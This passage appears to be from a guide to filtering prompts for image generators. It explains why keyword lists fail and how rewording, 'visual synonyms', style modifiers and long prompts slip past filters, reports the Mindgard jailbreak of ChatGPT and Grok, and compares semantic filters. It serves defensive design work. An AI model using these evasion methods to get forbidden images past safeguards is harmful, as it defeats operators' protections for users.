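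### Midjourney's banned anatomy

The best-known case of a list blocking too much comes from Midjourney. In February 2023, Melissa Heikkilä reported in *MIT Technology Review* that the service rejected prompts containing a range of words for the human reproductive system, such as "placenta" and "fallopian tubes", but accepted "liver" and "kidney". Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures while the company improved its AI.

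If prompts with these words often produced pictures that broke the rules, a small company might understandably have banned the words as the quickest remedy. But a picture of a liver can be just as gory as one of a placenta, and the ban also blocked people who wanted a diagram for a biology lesson or a leaflet about pregnancy.

In its *Community Guidelines*, Midjourney now states only that it will "block some text and image inputs automatically", and that an input which gets through is not necessarily allowed. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has the same wording in a copy from 11 September 2026. The guidelines don't specify whether a word list, a trained model or both do the blocking, and they list no banned words, so it's unclear from them whether "placenta" works today.

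Midjourney's guidelines tell users to avoid nudity, sexual organs and gore in images, and blocking anatomical words was a rough way to enforce that rule. Because the rules apply separately from the filter, Midjourney can keep its list of blocked words narrow and still act against users whose prompts get past it. Moderators can warn, temporarily suspend or ban them.

### One word, several meanings

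Zhao and colleagues also list "hacking", in a group of words about fraud and crime, but a single word can reveal little about a request. A filter with "hacking" on its list blocks all three of these prompts: "an old man with a hacking cough, charcoal sketch", "a thief hacking into a bank's computers" and "a tense hacking scene from a 1990s thriller, film still".

An exception for "hacking cough" would let the old man's prompt through. The film scene and the thief are harder to separate because both prompts show the same crime, and a longer phrase such as "hacking into" could appear in either. The operator has to decide what the service forbids. A picture of someone typing in a dark room doesn't teach anyone how to break into a bank, so an image generator may have no reason to block any of these prompts. "Hacking", "recipes" and "tutorial" make more sense on a list for a chatbot, which could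 write out instructions. An operator who borrows a list from another kind of product should check each entry against the harm that pictures can do.

Shortening a filter entry blocks even more harmless prompts. An operator who blocks the letters "hack" to catch "hacker", "hacked" and "hacking" will also block "a fishing shack at dawn".

### Why a keyword stack is a poor warning sign

Blocking keyword stacks would work poorly, even if users who want forbidden pictures often write them. A calculation shows why. All its figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, not measurements from any service.

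In a hypothetical example, a service receives one million prompts, and 1 in 1,000 is a request for forbidden content. That makes 1,000 forbidden prompts and 999,000 innocent ones. Keyword stacks appear in 70% of the forbidden prompts and 50% of the innocent ones.

| | Forbidden prompts | Innocent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a stack (blocked) | 700 | 499,500 |
| Without a stack (passed) | 300 | 499,500 |
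| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Blocking every stack stops 499,500 innocent prompts to catch 700 forbidden ones. The chance that a blocked prompt is forbidden is

700 / (700 + 499,500) ≈ 0.0014

or about 1 in 715. Before anyone looked for a stack, the chance was 1 in 1,000. Finding one makes a forbidden request about 1.4 times as likely, which is simply 70% divided by 50%.

The filter would hardly improve if more of the forbidden prompts had a stack. Even if all 1,000 did, the filter would catch them all but still block 499,500 innocent prompts, so only about 1 in 500 blocked prompts would be forbidden. That share depends mainly on how often the sign appears in innocent prompts. For half of the blocked prompts to be forbidden, a sign that appears in 70% of forbidden prompts could appear in only about 0.07% of innocent ones.

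A word that names the forbidden subject can meet that standard. Suppose the clown service has the same traffic, and "clown" appears in 70% of the requests for clowns and in 200 innocent prompts, mostly about fish. Blocking the word again catches 700 forbidden prompts, which make up nearly four in five of the prompts it blocks.

A trained classifier could still use a stack of quality keywords as one small piece of evidence among many, but that signal would be easy to evade. A user whose prompt is blocked because of "masterpiece, 8k, sharp focus" can delete those words and, on many current image models, get much the same picture.

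## Why rewording and stylistic framing get past a keyword filter

The clown service's rule is about pictures, but its keyword filter only compares strings, which are sequences of characters. Many different strings lead to the same picture, and a list of words covers only some of them. A user can ask for a clown without typing a listed word:

"a man in a baggy spotted suit, his face painted white, a red ball on his nose, squirting water from a flower on his lapel"

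An image generator would probably draw a clown, since most training pictures that combine these features show one. But the prompt doesn't contain the word "clown", so the filter finds no match. Reducing words to their base forms doesn't help, and neither does near matching of the kind NVIDIA uses in Cosmos. By that measure, the word in the prompt most similar to "clown" is "on", which scores 0.57, below the threshold of 0.9.

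Let *R* be the set of prompts that produce a clown at least half the time, and *L* the set of prompts that contain a word on the filter's list. *R* needs a cut-off because the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. The false negatives are the prompts in *R* but not in *L*, and the false positives are those in *L* but not in *R*. Adding a word to the list can only make *L* larger, so it never removes a false positive. It removes a false negative only if a prompt in *R* contains the new word and no word that was already on the list.

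*R* is very large. Suppose a clown has five recognisable features, English has six ways to phrase each, and any three features in any order are enough to produce an image of a clown. There are 10 ways to choose the features, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to phrase them and 6 ways to order them, which makes 12,960 prompts, not counting those that add a setting or a style modifier.

A short list could still catch all 12,960 prompts. Each prompt uses three of the five features, so it must include at least one of any three that the list covers. Blocking all six wordings of three features takes 18 of the example's 30 phrases. But "painted white" also describes fences, and "red ball" describes a toy. If people can describe a forbidden subject in ordinary words, a list that catches nearly every description will also block many innocent prompts.

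### What each extra word costs

A longer keyword list usually blocks more innocent prompts. Suppose again that the clown service receives a million prompts, and 1,000 of them ask for clowns. The word "clown" appears in 700 of those and in 200 innocent prompts. The operator then adds three more entries to the list, one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| List | Requests for clowns blocked | Innocent prompts blocked | Share of blocked prompts that ask for clowns |
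|---|---|---|---|
| "clown" | 700 | 200 | 78% |
| plus "red nose" | 790 | 800 | 50% |
| plus "face paint" | 850 | 3,300 | 20% |
| plus "circus" | 900 | 9,300 | 9% |

"Clown" blocks fewer than one innocent prompt for every three requests it catches. "Red nose" blocks nearly seven innocent prompts, mostly about reindeer and people with colds, for each extra request it catches. Adding "circus" blocks 120 innocent prompts for each extra request it catches, and 100 requests for clowns still get through.

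Real numbers would differ, but there is a reason to expect this pattern. The name of a forbidden thing often has few other uses, so a sensible operator adds it to the filter's list first. The remaining words describe the thing's parts and surroundings, and they also apply to other things.

An operator could instead block combinations, such as any prompt with both "white face" and "red nose". This would allow the reindeer prompt, but each combination matches fewer prompts than a single keyword does. The rule would miss the prompt for the man in the spotted suit, which contains neither exact phrase. The operator could keep adding rules for more words and looser combinations, but would gradually be building a prompt classifier by hand.

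### When another wording replaces the listed word

Synonyms are the easy part of this problem because a thing has a limited number of names. An operator can find most of them in dictionaries, including names in other languages, though some, such as "harlequin", also have innocent meanings.

Descriptions are much harder to filter, because people can always write another one or describe something else that looks the same. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) uses the term "visual synonyms" for harmless words that can produce content the company wants to moderate. Testers found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were susceptible to them.

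On the clown service, a visual synonym might be "a baker with flour all over his face and a cherry tomato stuck on his nose". The words describe a baker, but the picture could easily pass for a clown, and an operator would have to decide whether it counts as one.

A filter that understands words better therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness in prompt checks, including trained classifiers, and that a service needs several layers of protection. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025), by Cao, Miao and colleagues, tested the same automated attack against different filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack produced nudity in 81% of pictures with a word match, 63% with a text classifier and 32% with GuardT2I, a filter designed for adversarial prompts. These figures come from the image detector NudeNet,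 whose mistakes may have inflated them.

Word matching did worst, as expected from the many-strings argument. But the classifier still let through most of what the attack produced, so replacing a list with a trained model does not guarantee much better protection.

Sometimes the service does the rewording. In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before the picture model received them, partly to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects generically. This can prevent a forbidden picture if the new description is vague enough. But if the clown service's language model turns "a clown at a birthday party" into "a cheerful entertainer with a white face and a red nose at a birthday party", a keyword filter that checks only the rewritten prompt will pass a request that it would have blocked in the user's own words. Checking both versions, as Cosmos does, avoids this.

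### When the style brings the subject with it

Against a plain keyword filter, stylistic framing helps no more than adding "hacking" does if the prompt still contains a listed word.

The exception is a filter that makes allowances for art. Picasso painted harlequins and circus performers, and an art teacher might reasonably complain about a service that blocks prompts for them. If the operator responds by allowing "clown" whenever "oil painting" is also in the prompt, anyone can add those two words. The framing alone then gets the prompt past the filter, and the generator may still produce something that looks like a photograph.

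More often, framing gets past a list because the style makes the listed word unnecessary. For example, "a bank manager at his desk, in the style of a vintage circus poster" combines a harmless subject with an ordinary style. But many circus posters show clowns, so the generator may give the manager a white face and a red nose. Liu and Chilton saw the same kind of association when they asked for the textile style called mola and got fish.

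Liu, Ma and colleagues report in *Modifier Unlocked* that modifiers alone could turn harmless subjects into forbidden pictures. The average success rate was 74% across DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6, Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. They counted an everyday subject in a gory style as forbidden.

Whether that is the right way to count depends on the service's rules. A horror-film poster might be fine for adults but unacceptable in an app for children. The bank manager example is also unclear, because a rule against "pictures of clowns" doesn't specify whether a banker in greasepaint is a clown. An operator needs to decide such cases in writing before blaming the filter for missing them.

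Adding style words to the list would block legitimate requests, since most people who ask for a circus poster are designing one. A style word's effect also depends on the subject, so the operator can't judge the word alone. For example, "vintage circus poster" is more likely to add a clown to a picture of a man than to a picture of a teapot.

When a keyword stack gets a forbidden picture past a word list, the more likely explanation is that the user described the subject without naming it, or that one of the style modifiers added it. A longer stack has more modifiers, so there are more chances that one of them will add the subject. There is no similar reason to think that "masterpiece" or "8k" helps, since neither can undo a match.

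### When the model adds something nobody named

The clown that appears in an image generated from "a circus parade at night" is a different kind of failure, because the user may not have wanted one. The generator adds details that the prompt doesn't specify, and no list of words for clowns could have matched this prompt.

The best-known evidence that harmless-sounding prompts produce forbidden pictures comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). Schramowski, Brack and colleagues built a test set called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") from prompts that real people had typed. They searched Lexica, a site that collects Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, for 26 terms related to seven subjects, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. For each term they took the prompts of up to 250 top results, and after removing duplicates they had 4,703.

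Software that scores the toxicity of text rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two automatic image classifiers flagged it, and 39% of the pictures were flagged. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. A prompt's toxicity score was only weakly related to how often its pictures were inappropriate.

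One of the classifiers tends to flag unobjectionable pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put the judge's false positive rate at roughly 9%. If it wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable pictures and missed none of the others, the true share would be

(0.39 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.33

which is still about a third.

That third doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. Schramowski and colleagues found these prompts through Lexica's search, which compares the search term with the pictures, so the prompts had already produced pictures close to the forbidden subjects. The 1.5% comes from a toxicity score, and a prompt can contain a word that belongs on a keyword list without being toxic. For example, "a corpse in a flooded cellar" isn't insulting, but a service that forbids gore might list "corpse". The figure therefore doesn't prove that a keyword filter would miss 98.5% of the set.

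Schramowski and colleagues conclude that suppressing "bad" words does not reliably prevent problematic pictures. That seems right, but I2P supports it only indirectly and doesn't distinguish people who were surprised by a violent picture from people who had carefully described one.

Another experiment in *Safe Latent Diffusion* better isolates the model's own contribution. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion a short, ambiguous prompt about the human body, changing only the country's name, and generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. An image classifier found explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures on average, but in more than 75% of those for Japan. The training data had a similar imbalance. Of the 100 training pictures closest to the Japanese version of the prompt, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

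A keyword list seems unable to prevent this, because the word that made the difference was the name of a nationality. Blocking it would stop people from asking for Japanese gardens and train stations, and would penalise users for a bias in the training data.

OpenAI found milder versions of the problem while testing DALL·E 3. It distinguishes visual synonyms, where the user wants the forbidden content, from harmless prompts that aren't meant to produce it. An early version of the model could occasionally produce a suggestive picture from a description of someone enjoying a picnic in a park. It also sometimes drew public figures the user hadn't named.

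To keep public figures out of generated pictures, OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse requests for them, lengthened its blocklist, and added a classifier that checked the finished pictures. The blocklist could help only when someone typed a name. If the model added a public figure's face without being asked, only the classifier could detect it.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's early rewriting sometimes added people to scenes when the user hadn't asked for any. A filter that checks the rewritten prompt can catch these additions, but not what the image model adds later.

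### The ChatGPT and Grok cases

In 2026, the British AI security company Mindgard found that two widely used products could produce gruesome pictures from a request that named nothing forbidden. The first was ChatGPT. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, Mindgard slightly changed a popular prompt for getting funny pictures. The new version didn't specify a subject. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, produced images that Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, described as "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised, sometimes both together". The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) adds that the images included sexual violence and crime scenes.

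Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and at first received an automated reply. OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated the trend and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". It also said it has several layers of protection, combines automated systems with human review, and forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and attempts to get around its safeguards.

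The researchers said small changes to the prompt still worked after the new safeguards. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) calls this a "cat-and-mouse game".

Mindgard then told the news site Axios that the jailbreak also worked on Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. The images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's, and Garraghan thought differences in the training material might be the reason.

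SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios. The company warns in its terms of service that Grok may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or use suggestive or coarse language. That warning doesn't fit this case well because, according to Mindgard, the prompt never explicitly asked for such content.

When Axios tried the prompt itself, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be accurate. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing but refusals, while someone who tried a hundred times would almost certainly get at least one forbidden picture. (The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent.)

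None of these news reports gives a success rate, so they show that the failures were possible but not how common they were. Mindgard is also a security company, so striking findings are good publicity for it. Still, OpenAI didn't dispute the problem in its reply, and it changed its safeguards.

The ChatGPT case is more worrying than the failure of a keyword list alone, because OpenAI also uses other checks and the pictures got past all of them. The request would have been about as hard as possible for a keyword filter to catch, since it contained no forbidden subject to list. The operator could list the exact prompt, but any small change would make a new string that isn't on the list. OpenAI hasn't explained how its fixes worked, so it's unclear whether they failed in this way, but the outcome looks similar.

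### What a list still prevents

Many people who want a forbidden picture just name it in the prompt, some because they don't know the rules and others because they are curious about what will happen. A keyword filter stops them with little effort, and many probably give up. The prompts on which the list in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* did so well were also plainly worded.

Keyword lists can also block many attempts by more determined users. Cao and colleagues ran six other automated attacks against the same word match, and these produced nudity in 0.7% to 35% of pictures. One of them was considerably more successful against the trained classifier than against the list. The 81% figure comes from the most successful of the seven attacks, so it is relevant to an operator planning for determined attackers but is a poor estimate of what a typical user would achieve.

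A keyword list also makes evasion harder, because the user has to find a wording that avoids every listed word and still produces the intended image. A vaguer description is more likely to pass the filter but less likely to produce that image. If one rewording in five succeeds, a user needs five attempts on average. Some of the failed attempts will be logged as refusals, and the service can slow down an account with a run of refusals or ask a moderator to review it.

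The number of prompts a list blocks overstates how many pictures it prevents. Suppose the clown service blocks 700 of 1,000 requests, each from a different user, and the other 300 all produce clowns. If one in five blocked users rewords the prompt until it works, another 140 users get their clown. The list has then blocked 70% of the requests but prevented only 56% of the pictures. An operator can estimate this gap by checking what users type in the minutes after a refusal.

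Sharing further reduces the effort of getting past a filter. Once someone posts a prompt that works, everyone else can copy it, and a program that rewords prompts automatically can spare even the first person most of the work. A keyword list has a modest advantage over slower remedies here, because the operator can add a distinctive phrase from the shared prompt within minutes. This stops everyone who pastes the prompt unchanged, but people who alter the phrase will still get through.

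## Checking the meaning of a prompt instead of its words

A filter that checks a prompt's meaning might block the prompt for a man in a spotted suit, which the clown service's word list lets through. Developers have built several kinds of these filters, which differ in what they examine, how much they cost to run and which requests they miss.

### Trained prompt classifiers

Developers build a prompt classifier by collecting thousands of prompts, having people label each one as allowed or forbidden, and training a model to score the forbidden ones high and the others low. The operator then chooses a cut-off, and the service refuses every prompt that scores above it. A lower cut-off catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more innocent ones.

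The labelled examples largely determine what such a model can catch. If every forbidden example for the clown service contains "clown", the model may learn to detect little more than that word. The operator should include descriptions like the spotted suit among the forbidden examples, and clownfish and reindeer among the innocent ones.

*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested several existing classifiers on more than 30,000 prompts. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30% of the prompts labelled as forbidden and blocked 0.1% of the innocent ones. A free model called NSFW-text-classifier caught 73% but blocked 35% of the innocent ones. It took about 9 milliseconds per prompt, while the commercial services took 0.1 to 1.3 seconds, probably including the time to send the text over the internet.

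A classifier typically misses requests that don't resemble its training examples. Many commercial classifiers are designed for general text, such as comments and chat messages, where the wording itself is the harm. An image prompt can be polite and still describe a gory scene. OpenAI's service flagged only 2% of the milder prompts in I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues collected from the Lexica website.

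The 2% figure makes the filter look worse than it is, because Wang and colleagues counted every I2P prompt as forbidden. Schramowski and colleagues' automatic checks passed most of the pictures these prompts produced, so a filter should allow some of the prompts.

### Comparing a prompt with a list of concepts

Adding a new forbidden subject to a trained classifier usually means collecting examples and training it again, while a word list only needs a new entry. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that keeps the editable list but compares embeddings instead of letters.

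The operator writes a list of forbidden concepts, and the filter computes an embedding for each one in advance. The generator's own text encoder processes each prompt as usual. A small additional network then compares the result with every concept on the list, and the service blocks the prompt if its cosine similarity to any concept exceeds a cut-off. On the clown service, "a harlequin juggling oranges" should score high against "clown" even if the operator hasn't listed "harlequin".

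The additional network is needed because CLIP's embeddings alone work poorly for this comparison. Most of the words in "a clown juggling oranges in the rain" have nothing to do with clowns, yet all of them affect the embedding. The network uses cross-attention, which weights each token by its relevance to the concept being compared. For "clown", the tokens for "oranges" and "rain" should get little weight.

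To train the filter, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then write a harmless version of each prompt that kept the rest of the scene. Training pulled each forbidden prompt towards its concept and pushed the harmless version away. Without the harmless versions in training, the filter could hardly distinguish forbidden prompts from harmless ones when a synonym replaced the listed word.

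The table shows the share of prompts that each method classified correctly. Half of the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Prompt contains the listed concept | Synonym replaces it | Machine-made attack text replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| CLIP similarity alone | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Small language model as judge | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
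| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Latent Guard barely lost accuracy on synonyms, while the word list fell almost to chance. In the column where the list scored 80.5%, nearly all the forbidden prompts contain an entry on the list, so most of its errors there must be harmless prompts that happened to contain a listed string. On a separate set of concepts that Latent Guard had never seen in training, the list was slightly more accurate when the word itself appeared (89.5% against 86.7%) but no better than chance on synonyms.

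The filter is cheap. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond, and training took half an hour on one graphics card.

The filter typically misses subjects that nobody put on its list. When the list held only a tenth of the concepts, accuracy on an outside set of prompts fell from 79% to 55%. As with word lists, synonyms are the easy case. Liu and colleagues didn't report a separate test of descriptions that avoid every name for the subject, so it's unclear how closely the filter would match the spotted suit to "clown". The language model wrote training prompts of at most 20 words, so anyone who wants to use this filter on keyword stacks should add longer ones.

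### Turning the embedding back into text

Some attack programs produce prompts that look like gibberish to a person but have nearly the same embedding as a plainly worded forbidden request. A filter that examines the visible text has little evidence for blocking them. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead translates the embedding that the generator will use into ordinary English.

They did this with a language model trained to reconstruct a prompt from its embedding. They trained it on 10 million picture captions from the web and kept the sexual and violent ones, because the model couldn't write words that were missing from its training data. Training required no labels or examples of attacks.

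GuardT2I then checks the reconstructed text for any of 25 forbidden words and measures how similar it is to what the user typed. For a harmless prompt such as "a white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat", the two texts are nearly identical. If a string of nonsense is reconstructed as "a clown on a beach", the word check would catch "clown", and the mismatch alone would be suspicious.

Most of the combined filter's performance comes from the similarity check. Yang and colleagues measured each check by AUROC, the chance that a filter scores a random forbidden prompt as more suspicious than a random innocent one. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over four collections of prompts, the word list scored 60%, the similarity check 95%, and the two together 96%.

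GuardT2I is designed for prompts whose text hides their meaning, so it is likely to miss plain-English prompts that contain no listed word, such as the spotted-suit prompt. A good reconstruction would repeat that prompt almost word for word, so the filter would find no mismatch. Yang and colleagues report a similar failure with a prompt for a fake news picture of a famous politician, and suggest adding his name to the list.

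The check takes about 0.06 seconds, compared with almost 18 seconds to generate a picture on the same hardware. It can run while the generator is working and stop it early, so users wouldn't notice a delay.

How often GuardT2I blocks innocent prompts is much less certain. In its developers' test, it blocked 19% of them on average when the cut-off was set to catch 95% of forbidden prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 8% on picture captions from which they had removed sensitive words. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that GuardT2I blocked 73% of the captions in one collection and 48% in another. Different cut-offs may explain much of this variation. GuardT2I did best of the three filters in Cao and colleagues' comparison, but an operator who chose it for that reason without testing it on innocent prompts could end up refusing half of them.

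Prompts that stack style keywords might be especially prone to false alarms. A reconstruction that drops six of twenty style modifiers no longer matches the prompt very well, even if the prompt is harmless. Yang and colleagues mention false alarms on rare terms.

### A language model as judge or editor

OpenAI's image generators have moved from checking a prompt's words toward checking its meaning. DALL·E 2 checked prompts against a blocklist, and DALL·E 3 added a language model that can refuse or reword a request.

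A language model can judge a request without any special training. The operator gives it the written rules, the prompt and any earlier messages, and asks whether the request breaks the rules. This suits rules that are hard to express as a list. The clown service could write rules that allow clownfish and an empty circus tent but count a banker in greasepaint as a clown. The operator can change the rules by editing the text.

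The small language model in Liu and colleagues' comparison had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took 0.38 seconds per prompt. It classified about three in four prompts correctly when they used ordinary wording. Its accuracy hardly changed when a synonym replaced the listed concept, as one would expect from a model that doesn't use a list. The model is old, and current ones should be considerably more accurate, but they cost more to run.

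A language model still judges only the text, so the circus parade and the floury baker can get past it, as they can past other prompt checks. The user's prompt is also part of the judge's input, so its wording can influence the verdict as well as the picture. Operators should keep the rules separate from the user's text and have the judge return a fixed answer, such as "allow" or "refuse", that other software can check.

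A model can rewrite a harmful prompt instead of refusing it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes POSI, a small language model trained to turn harmful prompts into safe ones. According to the survey, POSI is meant for openly harmful requests, not for prompts designed to get around a filter.

Rewriting a prompt spares the user a refusal but may not produce the image they wanted. If the clown service changes "a clown at a birthday party" to "a magician at a birthday party", the user gets a picture of the wrong entertainer and may not know why. The service should at least say that it changed the request.

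### Detectors inside the text encoder

SafeGuider and AEIOU build a classifier on the generator's text encoder. The encoder has already done the computationally intensive work of processing the prompt, so the classifier can be tiny.

SafeGuider uses a single embedding, the one at CLIP's end marker, which draws on every token before it. Qi and colleagues trained a three-layer network to turn the embedding's 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the generator. For any other prompt, SafeGuider searches for tokens to remove until the score reaches 0.8 while the embedding stays reasonably similar to the original. The generator then makes a picture from the remaining tokens. On the clown service, "a clown holding a red umbrella" might produce a picture of a red umbrella.

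The dataset contained about 9,300 harmless captions, 8,600 forbidden prompts in indirect wording and 2,000 attack prompts containing odd strings of symbols. Qi and colleagues set aside a fifth of each group for testing and trained the network on the rest. They then tested it on collections from other sources.

| Test prompts | Share that SafeGuider classified wrongly |
|---|---|
| Familiar attacks, sexual content | 1.1% to 2.1% |
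| Familiar attacks, other forbidden content | 1.3% |
| Unfamiliar attacks, sexual content | 0.01% to 5.5% |
| Unfamiliar attacks, other forbidden content | 0.01% to 1.4% |
| Innocent captions, familiar source | 0.70% |
| Innocent captions, unfamiliar source | 0.15% |

The attack success rate that Qi and colleagues report for SafeGuider is the share of attacks that got past its classifier, whether or not the generator then produced a forbidden picture. The highest rate, 6.4%, came from a version for FLUX.1, a newer generator. The classifier added almost no time, but the search for tokens to remove was slower. The full system added about 12 seconds per prompt to the 65 seconds that generation took in their set-up.

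AEIOU looks further inside the text encoder, at its attention heads. Each layer has several of these small units, which each gather different information from the prompt before the layer combines their results. Wang and colleagues found that some heads separated violent prompts from innocent ones well, and others did the same for sexual or hateful prompts. Combining the heads' results into one embedding can blur those differences.

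For each head, AEIOU finds the direction that best separates forbidden training prompts from innocent ones. If *h* is the output of a head for a new prompt and *u* is that head's direction, the head's score is

*s* = (*h* · *u*) / |*u*|

which measures how far the output extends in the forbidden direction. The prompt's score is the average over all heads, and the service blocks the prompt if it exceeds a cut-off. The whole calculation takes 0.64 milliseconds with the encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

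With 2,000 training prompts, AEIOU caught 98.3% of forbidden prompts and blocked 0.85% of harmless ones. A version that Wang and colleagues trained without any attack prompts did just as well overall and caught 98% to 100% of the prompts from five attack programs. With only ten training prompts, AEIOU still caught 92% of forbidden prompts and blocked 2.8% of harmless ones.

Attackers who know how a filter works can do better than these tests suggest. The highest success rates for such attacks were 1.8% against SafeGuider, 24% against GuardT2I and about 30% against AEIOU, though the tests differed too much to rank the systems. Wang and colleagues cut AEIOU's figure to about 7% by adding 25 of the successful prompts to its training data and giving them extra weight.

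These results are impressive, but they may overstate how well detection works. In both evaluations, the innocent prompts were picture captions, such as "A lady flying a kite during the day in a park". Wang and colleagues also removed every caption that contained a sensitive word, which removed the hard cases. Many of the forbidden prompts, however, came from users of image generators, who often add style modifiers and quality keywords. A detector could therefore score well partly by learning to tell captions from user-written prompts.

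AEIOU flagged more than 96% of the I2P prompts, and SafeGuider flagged about 95% of the sexual ones and almost 99% of the rest. If most images generated from I2P prompts are acceptable, as Schramowski and colleagues' figures suggest, many of these flagged prompts may be false positives. It would be easy to check by running both detectors on harmless Lexica prompts containing terms like "masterpiece" and "8k". Until someone does, an operator shouldn't expect a false positive rate below 1% on real traffic.

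If a service received a million prompts and 1,000 of them were forbidden, even SafeGuider, with its 0.7% false-positive rate, would block about 7,000 innocent prompts. At most one in eight blocked prompts would be a forbidden request.

### Why a long prompt can hide a forbidden concept

A filter that gives the whole prompt one score can miss a forbidden subject among many harmless details. A simplified model shows why.

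Suppose a prompt names one forbidden concept and *k* unrelated ones, and the encoder simply adds up their embeddings:

*p* = *c* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ

Here *c* is the embedding of "clown", and the others stand for things like "oil painting" and "soft light". Each embedding has length 1, and they are all at right angles, so the similarity between any two of them is 0. To find the similarity between the prompt and "clown", multiply *p* by *c*. Only the "clown" part contributes, so *p* · *c* = 1. By Pythagoras, the length of *p* is √(*k* + 1). Therefore

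cos(*p*, *c*) = 1 / √(*k* + 1)

| Unrelated concepts (*k*) | Similarity to "clown" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.25 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the filter would block a prompt for a clown if it included up to five unrelated details and pass one with six. The request for a clown is just as clear in both prompts, and the generator may well draw one in both cases.

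In this model, innocent prompts always score 0, so the operator could lower the cut-off. With CLIP's real embeddings, innocent prompts score above 0, so a cut-off low enough to catch a clown among fifteen other details would also block many prompts that don't contain a clown.

Another remedy is to split the prompt at its commas and score every clause separately. "A clown" then scores 1 however many clauses follow it. But each clause is another chance for a mistake. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent clauses, and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks an innocent prompt with ten clauses is

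1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6%. To keep the rate for the whole prompt at 1%, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per clause. That requires a stricter cut-off, which lets more clowns through.

The errors won't be independent, because people reuse the same clauses. If the filter wrongly flags "sharp focus", it will block every prompt that contains that phrase. The operator can prevent the most widespread of these errors by checking the few hundred most common clauses by hand.

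Splitting a prompt into clauses also loses meaning that depends on several of them. In "a man with a white face, a red nose, enormous shoes", no clause describes a clown on its own. A service that scores clauses should therefore also score the whole prompt, although this adds another chance of a false positive.

Real encoders don't just add up concepts as the simplified model does, because attention gives some words more weight than others. Qi and colleagues found that, in ordinary captions, more than 80% of the end token's attention to the prompt went to words that carry meaning. Filler words should therefore dilute a prompt less than the formula predicts, though this may not hold for style keywords such as "oil painting", which also carry meaning.

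Concepts aren't at right angles either. "Vintage circus poster" is related to "clown", so adding it could raise the score. Quality keywords resemble one another, which makes the dilution worse in a plain sum. If all *k* additions pointed in the same direction, the similarity would be 1/√(*k*² + 1), or 0.32 for three of them instead of 0.50. But a real encoder may respond much less to the third synonym for "beautiful" than to the first.

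The published evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' test, CLIP similarity alone did little better than guessing, which they attribute to the other words in the prompt. Wang and colleagues also found that innocent and forbidden prompts overlapped when they plotted one embedding per prompt. Yet SafeGuider works from one embedding per prompt and made few errors. Its accuracy is compatible with the overlap in Wang and colleagues' plot, because the plot shows only two dimensions, while a trained classifier can use all 768 and learn to ignore most of what the style words change.

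The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect but not its size in a particular filter. The clown service can measure it by scoring the same requests for clowns with no style modifiers, with five and with twenty. (Output checks have a similar problem with a small figure in a large scene.)

### Checking all the text that the generator uses

A filter can also miss a concept because it processes less of the prompt than the generator does. SafeGuider's classifier for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the same 77-token limit as the generator, so both cut off the prompt at the same point, but the limits may differ with another generator.

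FLUX.1 has two text encoders, CLIP and a larger one called T5, which can accept a longer prompt. A filter that used only CLIP could miss a clown near the end of a long prompt while T5 passed it on to the generator. Qi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for T5's embeddings when they adapted SafeGuider to FLUX.1. They also suggest that SafeGuider could work with other generators by running its own copy of CLIP on the prompt, but this is safe only if something else checks the text beyond CLIP's limit.

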